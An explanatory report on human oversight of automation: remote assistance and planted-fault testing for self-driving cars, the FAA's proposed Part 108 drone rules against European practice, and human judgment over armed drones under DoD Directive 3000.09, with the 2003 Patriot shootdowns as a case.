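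Combinations of people and AI tended to underperform when people chose between options. They did better when people created something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no clear difference on average. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that showing a remote worker the car's reasoning will improve the worker's answers.

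Few of these tasks resembled driving. Most participants judged a fixed image, text or record on a computer, with time to think. The findings have very little bearing on a safety driver who has to notice a hazard and brake. They are more relevant to a remote worker who studies a scene while the car waits. Even there, average accuracy can hide the most serious errors, because a worker could correct many harmless ones and still let a car drive into the path of a child.

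Vehicle designers should ask staff about things they judge better than the software does, and measure that advantage for each type of question. Staff may be better at reading a police officer's gesture but worse at estimating whether a gap is wide enough.

### Wording the question

The question in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was a delivery van, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would show which fact the worker disputed:

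1. Is the vehicle ahead a school bus?
2. Are its red lights flashing?
3. Is a stop arm extended?

Each question needs a "cannot tell" answer that keeps the car stopped. If the worker says the vehicle is not a school bus but also reports an extended stop arm, the software can detect the contradiction. Three questions take longer to answer than one, but a car already stopped for a school bus can wait a few more seconds.

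The car should also require positive evidence, such as "The lights are off and the stop arm is folded", before it takes the more dangerous action. A bare "No" may only mean that the worker didn't see anything. If most questions about possible school buses turn out to concern ordinary vehicles, staff may get into the habit of answering "No", just as people searching for tools became more likely to miss them when the tools were rare.

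### Showing the scene before the machine's view

A worker who sees the machine's conclusion first may look only for evidence that supports it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the designs that reduced it most the lowest, so a company that chooses the display its staff prefer may end up with more overreliance.

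A remote worker for a self-driving car could first see unmarked video from several cameras and report what is there. The display would then add the car's labels and proposed path, and the worker would answer again. Recording both answers would show how often the added information led the worker to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it led them to correct a mistake.

Targeted checks can work better than trying to check everything. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. This is a sensible use of limited time, provided somebody also samples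 the apparently easy cases, where the system can make unexpected errors with high confidence.

### Asking a second person

A car's own doubt is evidence, and one human answer should not always cancel it. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that a vehicle is a school bus with active signals. Suppose also that workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. After a worker says "No", the chance that the signals are active is

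(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 7.5%

About one such "No" in 13 would send the car past children getting on a bus, even though the worker is right 98% of the time. If a second worker independently says "No" too, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 0.17%, or one in 600. The figures are invented, but they show why a company should look at the car's estimate and the person's answer together.

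A second person answering the same request should not see the first answer. A separate camera view also helps, since two people looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake. Asking twice about everything would double the work, so the company could limit second opinions to answers that contradict the car's estimate and would release the car into a situation where an error could kill. In a fleet that makes 9,000 requests an hour, getting second opinions on 2% of them would add 180 answers an hour. At 20 seconds each, that is about one person's full-time work.

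### When person and machine disagree

A double check, in which the car moves only when the person and the software both clear it, also gives a simple rule for disagreements. The car stays stopped if the worker reports a flashing light that the software hasn't detected, or if the software still detects a stop arm after the worker reports no light. The behaviour of other drivers should count for little, because in Austin four of them passed the bus illegally before the worker answered.

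The designer has to decide which action is safer in each situation. Staying stopped is safer beside a school bus but may be dangerous on a railway crossing. Stopping also causes problems when many cars are uncertain at once, as Waymo found in the San Francisco blackout. A disagreement therefore needs a deadline for resolving it and a fallback, such as turning away from the bus where that is lawful.

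### Shifts, breaks and practice

The companies that replied to Senator Markey organise their remote staff's working time differently.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and additional breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
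| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a night shift | Staff can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

None of the letters gives error rates by hour of the shift, so they don't show which arrangement works best. Answering varied requests is also less monotonous than watching a dial. But a company should have stronger evidence that staff stay accurate through a 12-hour night shift than through a day shift with a break every 75 minutes, and it could get this by comparing mistakes in the first and last hours. Scheduled breaks are safer than relying on people to notice their own fatigue, especially if managers also judge them on speed. Waymo measures its staff on both correctness and handling time.

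Staff who rarely meet dangerous cases need to practise them. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations, and Waymo requires recertification every six months. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on each answer. A few minutes of such practice at the start of a shift could help more than a longer course twice a year.

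### Measuring the check with planted faults

Reviewing ordinary sessions is a slow way to find out how many dangerous errors people catch. If one session in 1,000 involves such an error, an audit of 500 sessions has a 61% chance of containing none. A company can learn more by planting known errors and counting how many people catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

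The company could test its remote assistance staff by taking recorded scenes, adding a wrong plan or a misleading label from the machine, and placing them in the normal queue of requests. No vehicle would act on the answers. The scenes have to look like live ones, or staff will recognise the test and take extra care. They should include errors that real cars have made, such as treating an active school bus as parked, and new errors devised by people who don't work on the software.

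The catch rate *h* is the number of planted faults caught divided by the number planted, *n*. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

**1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*) ÷ *n*)**

| What the company wants to know | Planted faults needed |
|---|---|
| A catch rate near 70%, to within 10 percentage points | 81 |
| The same rate, to within 5 points | 323 |
| The same rate, to within 3 points | 897 |
| That the rate is above 90%, if staff miss none | 29 |
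| That the rate is above 95%, if staff miss none | 59 |
| That the rate is above 99%, if staff miss none | 299 |

The company needs about 80 faults to tell a good check from a poor one, and about 300 to get a usable estimate of the catch rate. If two displays had true catch rates of 70% and 80%, it would need about 290 faults for each display to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

These numbers are right only if every test is independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. If ten people take 32 tests each and each person's answers are moderately correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the 320 tests provide only as much information as about 78 independent ones. If 64 people take five tests each, they provide as much as about 229. Testing many people a few times each, across all shifts, is therefore better than testing a few people repeatedly.

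The company must also measure needless overrides, because staff could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Measuring them requires scenes in which the machine was right. If staff wrongly reject about 5% of these scenes, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 of them. Most can come from ordinary work, but reviewers who don't know the worker's answer have to decide whether the machine was right in each.

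Looking at both rates together separates good judgment from caution. Suppose one worker catches 90% of faults and needlessly rejects 20% of correct actions, while another catches 80% and rejects 3%. Psychologists measure how well a person tells the two apart with

***d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(needless-override rate)**

where *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first worker scores 2.1 and the second 2.7, so the second is better at distinguishing errors from correct actions, despite catching fewer of them. Which worker does more good still depends on the relative harm of a missed error and a needless override. The first may simply need different instructions, while a worker with a low *d′* needs better information or training.

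If the company plants a fault in one of every ten requests, staff will expect faults and catch more than they would in normal service. One in 200 is more realistic, but planting 323 faults then takes 64,600 requests. A fleet making 9,000 requests an hour reaches that in about seven hours, and one making 300 an hour needs nine days. The company can also keep planting faults permanently, so that staff always work under the conditions in which they are measured. The extra faults may also help them stay alert.

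Safety drivers need a different test, because planting a real steering fault on a public road would endanger people. A company can plant the fault in a simulator or on a closed track, late in a long, uneventful drive and without warning the driver. On public roads, it can review a random sample of in-car video to check that drivers are paying attention, which Uber had the means to do before the crash in Tempe.

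Testing only the staff would have missed part of what went wrong in Austin. The company also needs to measure how often its software rejects wrong answers, in this case by answering "No" in simulation while the stop arm is extended. It should repeat both tests after each major software release, because a new version will make different mistakes, which staff who learned to catch the old ones may not recognise.

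## Arranging oversight of civilian drones flown out of sight

A delivery drone carries no passengers, so its mistakes mainly endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft. It has less time than a stopped car to wait for advice, because hovering drains its battery. American rules now make one pilot responsible for each small-drone flight. For drones that fly out of sight, the government has proposed making a company responsible instead, with software doing nearly all the flying.

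### One pilot for each flight

Most commercial drone flights in the United States come under Part 107 of the aviation regulations. A certificated remote pilot is responsible for each flight and must keep the drone in sight. The certificate requires a knowledge test but no test of flying skill. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, and a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time.

A pilot also needs a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Large delivery companies use separate rules written for air carriers, and operators of heavy crop-spraying drones rely on exemptions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the uncrewed-vehicle trade association AUVSI, describes the result as a patchwork that has limited how far companies can expand.

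### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) at or below 400 feet. In the preamble, the FAA proposes to shift "certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). The company operating the drones would appoint an *operations supervisor*, whom the preamble describes as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all its drones. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the flights and, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary".

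Neither would need a pilot certificate. The company would train its own staff, and a coordinator would need five hours' experience with the particular model in the previous 12 months. Both would have to pass a government security check.

The supervisor's "final authority" covers the whole operation, including whether staff are properly trained and whether flights comply with the rules. The supervisor may not be watching any particular drone. During a flight, the coordinator is the person on the loop, because the drone carries on unless the coordinator intervenes.

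DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do, which would let the FAA approve a drone that flies with nobody monitoring it. However, the FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two positions required at companies with an operating certificate. The final rule needs to settle when a coordinator is required, because having no coordinator matters more than having an unlicensed one.

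The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once, and the manufacturer would state how many one coordinator can handle. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) adds that a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. Emergencies set the stricter limit, which an estimate based on ordinary flights would miss. Suppose a thunderstorm forces one person to divert ten drones, and each takes 30 seconds. The last drone waits four and a half minutes, during which it flies 5.4 kilometres at 20 metres per second. A single command that sends every drone to a safe landing site would remove the queue.

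Part 108 is still a proposal. The FAA (2025) notice received 1,025,014 public comments, according to its official record. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, on 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the final rule.

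### Commands without a joystick

The proposal requires what the FAA calls *simplified user interaction*. It rules out designs in which the coordinator flies by hand with pedals, a stick, a yoke, a throttle or a hobbyist's joystick controller. The coordinator may use buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading".

A coordinator can override a drone's planned route without flying the drone themselves. For example, if they learn that an ambulance helicopter is about to land in a field on the route, they can tell the drone to turn away, and the software then sets the motor speeds and keeps the drone stable.

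These commands are enough when the drone is flying properly but heading to the wrong place. They help much less when the flight software has failed, because that software has to carry them out. If a drone has lost track of its position, a skilled pilot with a joystick and a good camera view might still be able to land it in an empty field.

But flying by hand is difficult when the pilot can't see the aircraft. The proposal would allow speeds of up to 87 knots, or about 45 metres per second. At that speed, if half a second passes between an event and the drone's response to the pilot's correction, the drone travels about 22 metres in the meantime. Most small drones also need software to stay level even when a person is steering, so manual control still depends partly on the automation.

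### The dispute over the human backstop

Many operators want to keep manual control of their drones. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises comments arguing that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally opposes" abolishing the remote pilot's role.

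Training has also drawn complaints. DroneXL (2025) reports that Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, compared coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. Pilot Institute warned that companies could invent minimal courses that leave staff poorly prepared. Daleo's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that groups representing crewed-aircraft pilots also object to the lighter training and oversight.

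Some of the critics have money at stake. A speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* notes that today's pilots would have to buy new drones, and a school that sells pilot courses gains from a certificate requirement. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the number of objections, though they don't make the critics' safety argument wrong.

The FAA argues that the pilot's role has already shrunk. In the preamble, it writes that drone companies increasingly depend on technology, and less on people stepping in, to keep flights safe. It also argues that Part 107 tests pilots because drones flown under it depend heavily on hand flying, whereas Part 108 would move most of the pilot's functions to the aircraft. The aircraft would therefore have to meet stricter requirements, including backup power and propulsion, and equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft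 that broadcast their position. Companies would also use data services that plan flights to keep drones' paths from conflicting.

Before approval, a drone would have to complete 150 hours of test flights without a failure that made it unsafe. Passing this test would be weak evidence of safety by itself, because the true rate of such failures could still be as high as one per 50 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company flying 100 drones for two hours a day each would average four unsafe failures a day. The FAA would also rely on industry standards for design and testing, which would have to provide most of the assurance.

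The two sides disagree less than the comments suggest. A coalition that includes Pilot Institute would keep most of the proposal for automated flights and add a second option, described in DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025). A certificated pilot with ten hours' experience on a drone model would fly one drone of that model, by hand or along a simple programmed route. This option would cover only low-risk flights, such as crop spraying below 50 feet or inspections within 200 feet of a structure.

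This division is sensible because an inspection pilot working slowly beside a bridge has time to see a problem and correct it. The case for a joystick is weaker for a fast delivery drone several miles away. The FAA could test the wider claim by using records from flights under existing waivers to count how often a pilot's manual takeover prevented a crash, caused one or made no difference.

### Do the requirements follow the cost of error?

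The proposal requires a *permit* for smaller, lower-risk operations and a *certificate* for the rest. The FAA sorts the ground below into five categories of population density, from Category 1, the least dense, to Category 5, the most dense. The table gives the main limits for four kinds of operation.

| Operation | With a permit | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 drones, 55 lb each, up to Category 3 | No fleet limit, 110 lb each |
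| Aerial surveying | 25 drones, 110 lb each, up to Category 3 | No fleet limit, 1,320 lb each; those over 110 lb only up to Category 4 |
| Crop spraying | 10 drones, 1,320 lb each, Category 1 only | No fleet limit, up to Category 3 |
| Recreation | 1 drone, 55 lb, up to Category 3 | Not available |

These limits broadly follow how much harm an error could do. At the same speed, a 1,320-pound drone has 24 times the kinetic energy of a 55-pound one. At 87 knots, the heavier drone has about as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 63 mph, so it makes sense to keep a permit holder's heaviest drones over nearly empty land. A larger fleet exposes more people to the same software fault, so the proposal requires its operator to hold a certificate. Certificate holders need a formal safety management system, a training programme and a risk assessment for people on the ground, and the FAA supervises them more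 closely.

A coordinator overseeing a half-tonne drone would have the same simple commands as one overseeing a small parcel drone, and neither would need a certificate. The extra oversight for the heavier drone happens mostly before take-off. That is reasonable for failures that develop in two or three seconds, but some emergencies last longer. If a heavy drone is losing power and could reach either a car park or a playing field, a well-trained coordinator has a real decision to make. The FAA could scale the five-hour minimum with the drone's weight and the population density below it.

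Population density is also an incomplete measure of risk. DLA Piper reports complaints that many drones work over mines, building sites and energy plants, where fences, access controls and parachutes reduce the danger whatever the density nearby. Population data can miss temporary crowds, such as a festival in a normally empty field. The proposal would ban flights over large open-air gatherings, but someone at the company must first find out about them.

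Crop-spraying planes and rescue helicopters fly low even over empty country, so the number of people on the ground is also a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. A collision with one could kill everyone on board. Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system. In many places, a crewed aircraft without ADS-B or a similar device would have to give way to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft using airports, those in busy controlled airspace and those over the most densely populated areas.

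The drones would not be allowed to transmit ADS-B, so even a pilot with a receiver could not use it to detect them. A small drone is hard to see from a cockpit, and a balloon can barely steer to avoid one. AOPA (2025), which represents private pilots, calls reliance on electronic signals for avoiding collisions "unsafe and unfeasible" and points out that ADS-B is unreliable at low altitude. Under the proposed right-of-way rule, the last person able to prevent a collision may not know the drone is there. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

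### The European method

The European Union's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, divides flights into three categories. *Open* flights are low-risk, stay in sight and need no advance authorisation. *Specific* flights, which include most out-of-sight flights, usually need authorisation from a national authority based on a risk assessment. *Certified* flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall under rules much like those for crewed aircraft.

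The usual assessment for the specific category, known as SORA, starts with a ground-risk score based on the drone's size, its speed and the population density below. In version 2.5, each tenfold rise in density generally adds one point. A drone up to a metre across scores 4 over land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, and 5 where there are up to 5,000. A parachute can lower the score, and flights over a site closed to the public start with a low one. The assessors separately rate the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two results together set a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the aircraft, procedures and crew training.

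This addresses two of the American complaints, because operators get credit for protective measures and the risk in the air counts separately. It also ties crew competence to risk more directly than Part 108 would. The disadvantage is the work of assessing individual operations. American commenters have already objected that Part 108's requirement for FAA approval of every flying area would amount to another waiver system.

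European law also keeps the role of remote pilot. When a drone flies automatically, the pilot is the person who monitors its course and can change it at any time. Operators can't fly drones in the open category if the pilot has no means of intervening, but they can seek authorisation for such flights in the specific category. European regulators therefore permit both manual and highly autonomous flying, and examine whether each suits the operation.

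### Two accidents with Amazon's drones

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Bloomberg's 2025 account of the NTSB's records, the drones' laser altitude sensors gave false readings in light rain. The software then registered the drones as landed and switched off their motors, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet.

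Each drone would have taken a little under four seconds to fall. No coordinator could have understood the fault and corrected it in that time, and neither a heading command nor a joystick works on a drone whose motors have stopped. The software should have required a second, independent sign that the drone was on the ground before cutting the power. A supervisor could have helped only between the two crashes, by stopping further launches and sending any drone still in the air away from people.

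On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flying one behind the other struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB and the FAA opened investigations. The accident shows where simple commands would be enough, because the crane was standing still and anyone who knew about it could have closed that airspace before the first drone took off. It did not test Part 108's staffing rules, since Amazon flew under existing approvals. Amazon later introduced extra visual inspections for movable obstacles such as cranes.

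After the first collision, a command to turn or climb could have saved the second drone if somebody had given it in time. A drone one kilometre behind, flying at 30 metres per second, would reach the crane in 33 seconds. In that time the coordinator would have to notice that a drone was missing, suspect an obstacle instead of a mechanical fault, and identify the next drone on the route. Software can respond faster by holding or diverting every drone on a route as soon as one goes missing. A person can then look at the last camera images, telephone the site and decide when flights may resume.

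## Keeping human judgment over armed drones

An armed drone is built to destroy things and kill people, so its dangerous errors are hitting the wrong target and hitting the right one after circumstances have changed. It is easier to oversee than a self-driving car in one respect, because holding fire is usually safer than stopping in traffic. But an enemy may be trying to cut the link to the person who would approve the attack.

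### The steps of a strike

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher last seen near an orchard. The table divides the strike into six steps.

| Step | What happens | What a person can decide | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The drone flies over an area looking for launchers | The boundaries, the time limit and what to look for | The drone can continue within those limits |
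| Identify | Software or an operator works out what an object is | Whether it really is a launcher, and who is near it | Nobody checks the software's answer |
| Select | Someone or something picks this launcher as the target | Which object to attack, if any | Only a selection made earlier is a human one |
| Approve | Someone authorises the attack | Whether to attack now | No new approval can arrive |
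| Guide | The drone steers towards the launcher | Corrections to its aim | Onboard software can finish the approach |
| Abort | The drone breaks off | Whether something has changed | Only the software can break off |

A person who selects and approves a target may still lose control of the drone before impact. If the drone dives at 50 metres per second from a kilometre away, the operator has 20 seconds to call it off. If jamming cuts the link at 400 metres, nobody can stop the drone during the last eight seconds. A person walking towards the target could cover 12 metres in that time.

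People can also approve a strike based on wrong information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. An officer who checked the target against the same data would have made the same mistake.

### The Pentagon's three categories

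American policy classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The definitions are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the weapon to the target.
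- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.
- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets people step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon is "in the loop", meaning that the weapon can select a target but can't attack it until the operator approves. The operator of a supervised weapon is "on the loop", meaning that the weapon can attack without approval but the operator can step in to stop it.

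The boundary between the categories depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* therefore calls the Israeli Harpy drone arguably autonomous, because it has been able to detect and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s.

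Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. At 20 km/h, each tank could be up to 6.7 kilometres from where it started, so the search area could cover about 140 square kilometres. Unless the drones can tell the original tanks from others of the same model, they are in effect attacking a class of target. A developer could avoid this problem by making the operator's selection expire after a set time, or as soon as the group breaks up, so that a person has to choose again.

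A weapon's category can also depend on how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must decide whether to attack each target a drone finds. A software setting or a change of orders could turn such a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

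### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

The Pentagon directive does not require a person to approve every strike. If senior officials had approved a drone for the purpose, a commander could send it to attack any enemy radar in a stretch of desert over the next two hours. The commander would exercise judgment over the operation, but nobody would decide whether to strike each radar. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the directive's 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",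 according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". American forces may have used their weapons that way, but the directive does not require it.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or request the operator's input. Operators need clear information about what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. After changing the software, developers must check that critical safety features still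 work. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its purpose, not for the lowest possible risk, which could be achieved by never firing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military uses them. The officials check the legal review, the test plans or results, and whether the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the surroundings requires a new review. Some weapons don't need senior review:

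- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when there is likely to be the least time for testing.

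These exemptions make the definition of a target group important, because a developer who persuades the Pentagon that a hunting swarm is semi-autonomous avoids the senior review. Outsiders are unlikely to spot such a case. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no official statement that the country hadn't.

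### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to finish it and requires a review every year.

It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or, if so, what it changed. Two later reports on military AI, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2 December 2026), do not mention a new version. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to the rules.

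The administration's memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A commander who withdrew a weapon after its first wrong strike might satisfy that definition, so the definition is weaker than a requirement for human approval.

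The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the military down while its competitors developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect soldiers and make strikes more precise, which would spare civilians. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

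Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. He had received no answer to his letter by the time of that interview.

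Horowitz is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he points out that officials already expected to revise the directive, and he finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own side, but they depend on testing to tell which weapons are reliable, and the evidence on testing is discouraging. NPR describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut funding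 for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A faster process could still be careful with more testers, but reducing their number would rule that out.

Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law on 10 June that would put much of the 2023 directive into statute. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and return to manual control when something fails. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses, and the law would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

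If a drone keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link, its operator can no longer supervise it or take manual control. The final law would need to settle whether such a drone may continue and, if so, under what limits. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would extend the directive to mission planning. The directive would then cover software that draws up target lists, where an error made before launch can lead to a wrong strike.

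The AI company Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of these systems in autonomous weapons.

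### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under meaningful human control. Two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gave this phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
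- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose an analyst uses live video to identify the launcher by the orchard, and the commander approves the attack because no civilians are nearby. Jamming then cuts the link to the drone. In the last minute of flight, an ambulance parks beside the launcher, but the software recognises only launchers, so the drone attacks.

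This strike fails the tracking condition even though a person approved it. The absence of civilians was one of the commander's reasons for attacking, and the drone could not respond when that changed. The drone would come closer to meeting the condition if it broke off its attack whenever another vehicle came within 50 metres of the launcher. The enemy could exploit such a rule by parking lorries beside its launchers, so the developer would have to accept some failed attacks.

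The strike also fails the tracing condition if the commander wrongly thought the drone could recognise an ambulance and nobody else had accepted responsibility for its inability to do so. If the commander knew the drone couldn't recognise one and chose to attack with a minute of flight still to go, the decision traces back to a person who understood the risk, so the strike could satisfy tracing while still failing tracking.

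A weapon system can fail both conditions even when an operator approves every strike, and one that selects its own targets could in principle meet them. For example, an automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles may respond well to the captain's reasons if it fires only at fast objects heading for the ship, and if the captain knows its limits and decides when to switch it on.

The conditions don't specify which reasons a weapon must respond to, or how well, but a developer could still turn them into tests. To test tracking, testers could simulate the attack many times, adding an ambulance, a child or surrendering soldiers, and count how often the drone breaks off. To test tracing, they could ask the commander to predict the results. A commander whose predictions are often wrong does not understand the weapon well enough to take responsibility for it.

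### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Soldiers were operating the system in both cases.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence (2004) found in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not reply to the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

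The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The system's criteria for recognising a missile were also broad, and the crew had learned in training to react to general types of threat but not to spot false alarms. They had the authority to hold fire and some time to think, but very little information that could have shown them the system was wrong.

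On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes an officer who ordered the launchers to be made ready, without intending them to fire. The soldiers thought firing would require another human decision, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

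The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile in one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Soldiers who trained mainly against real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

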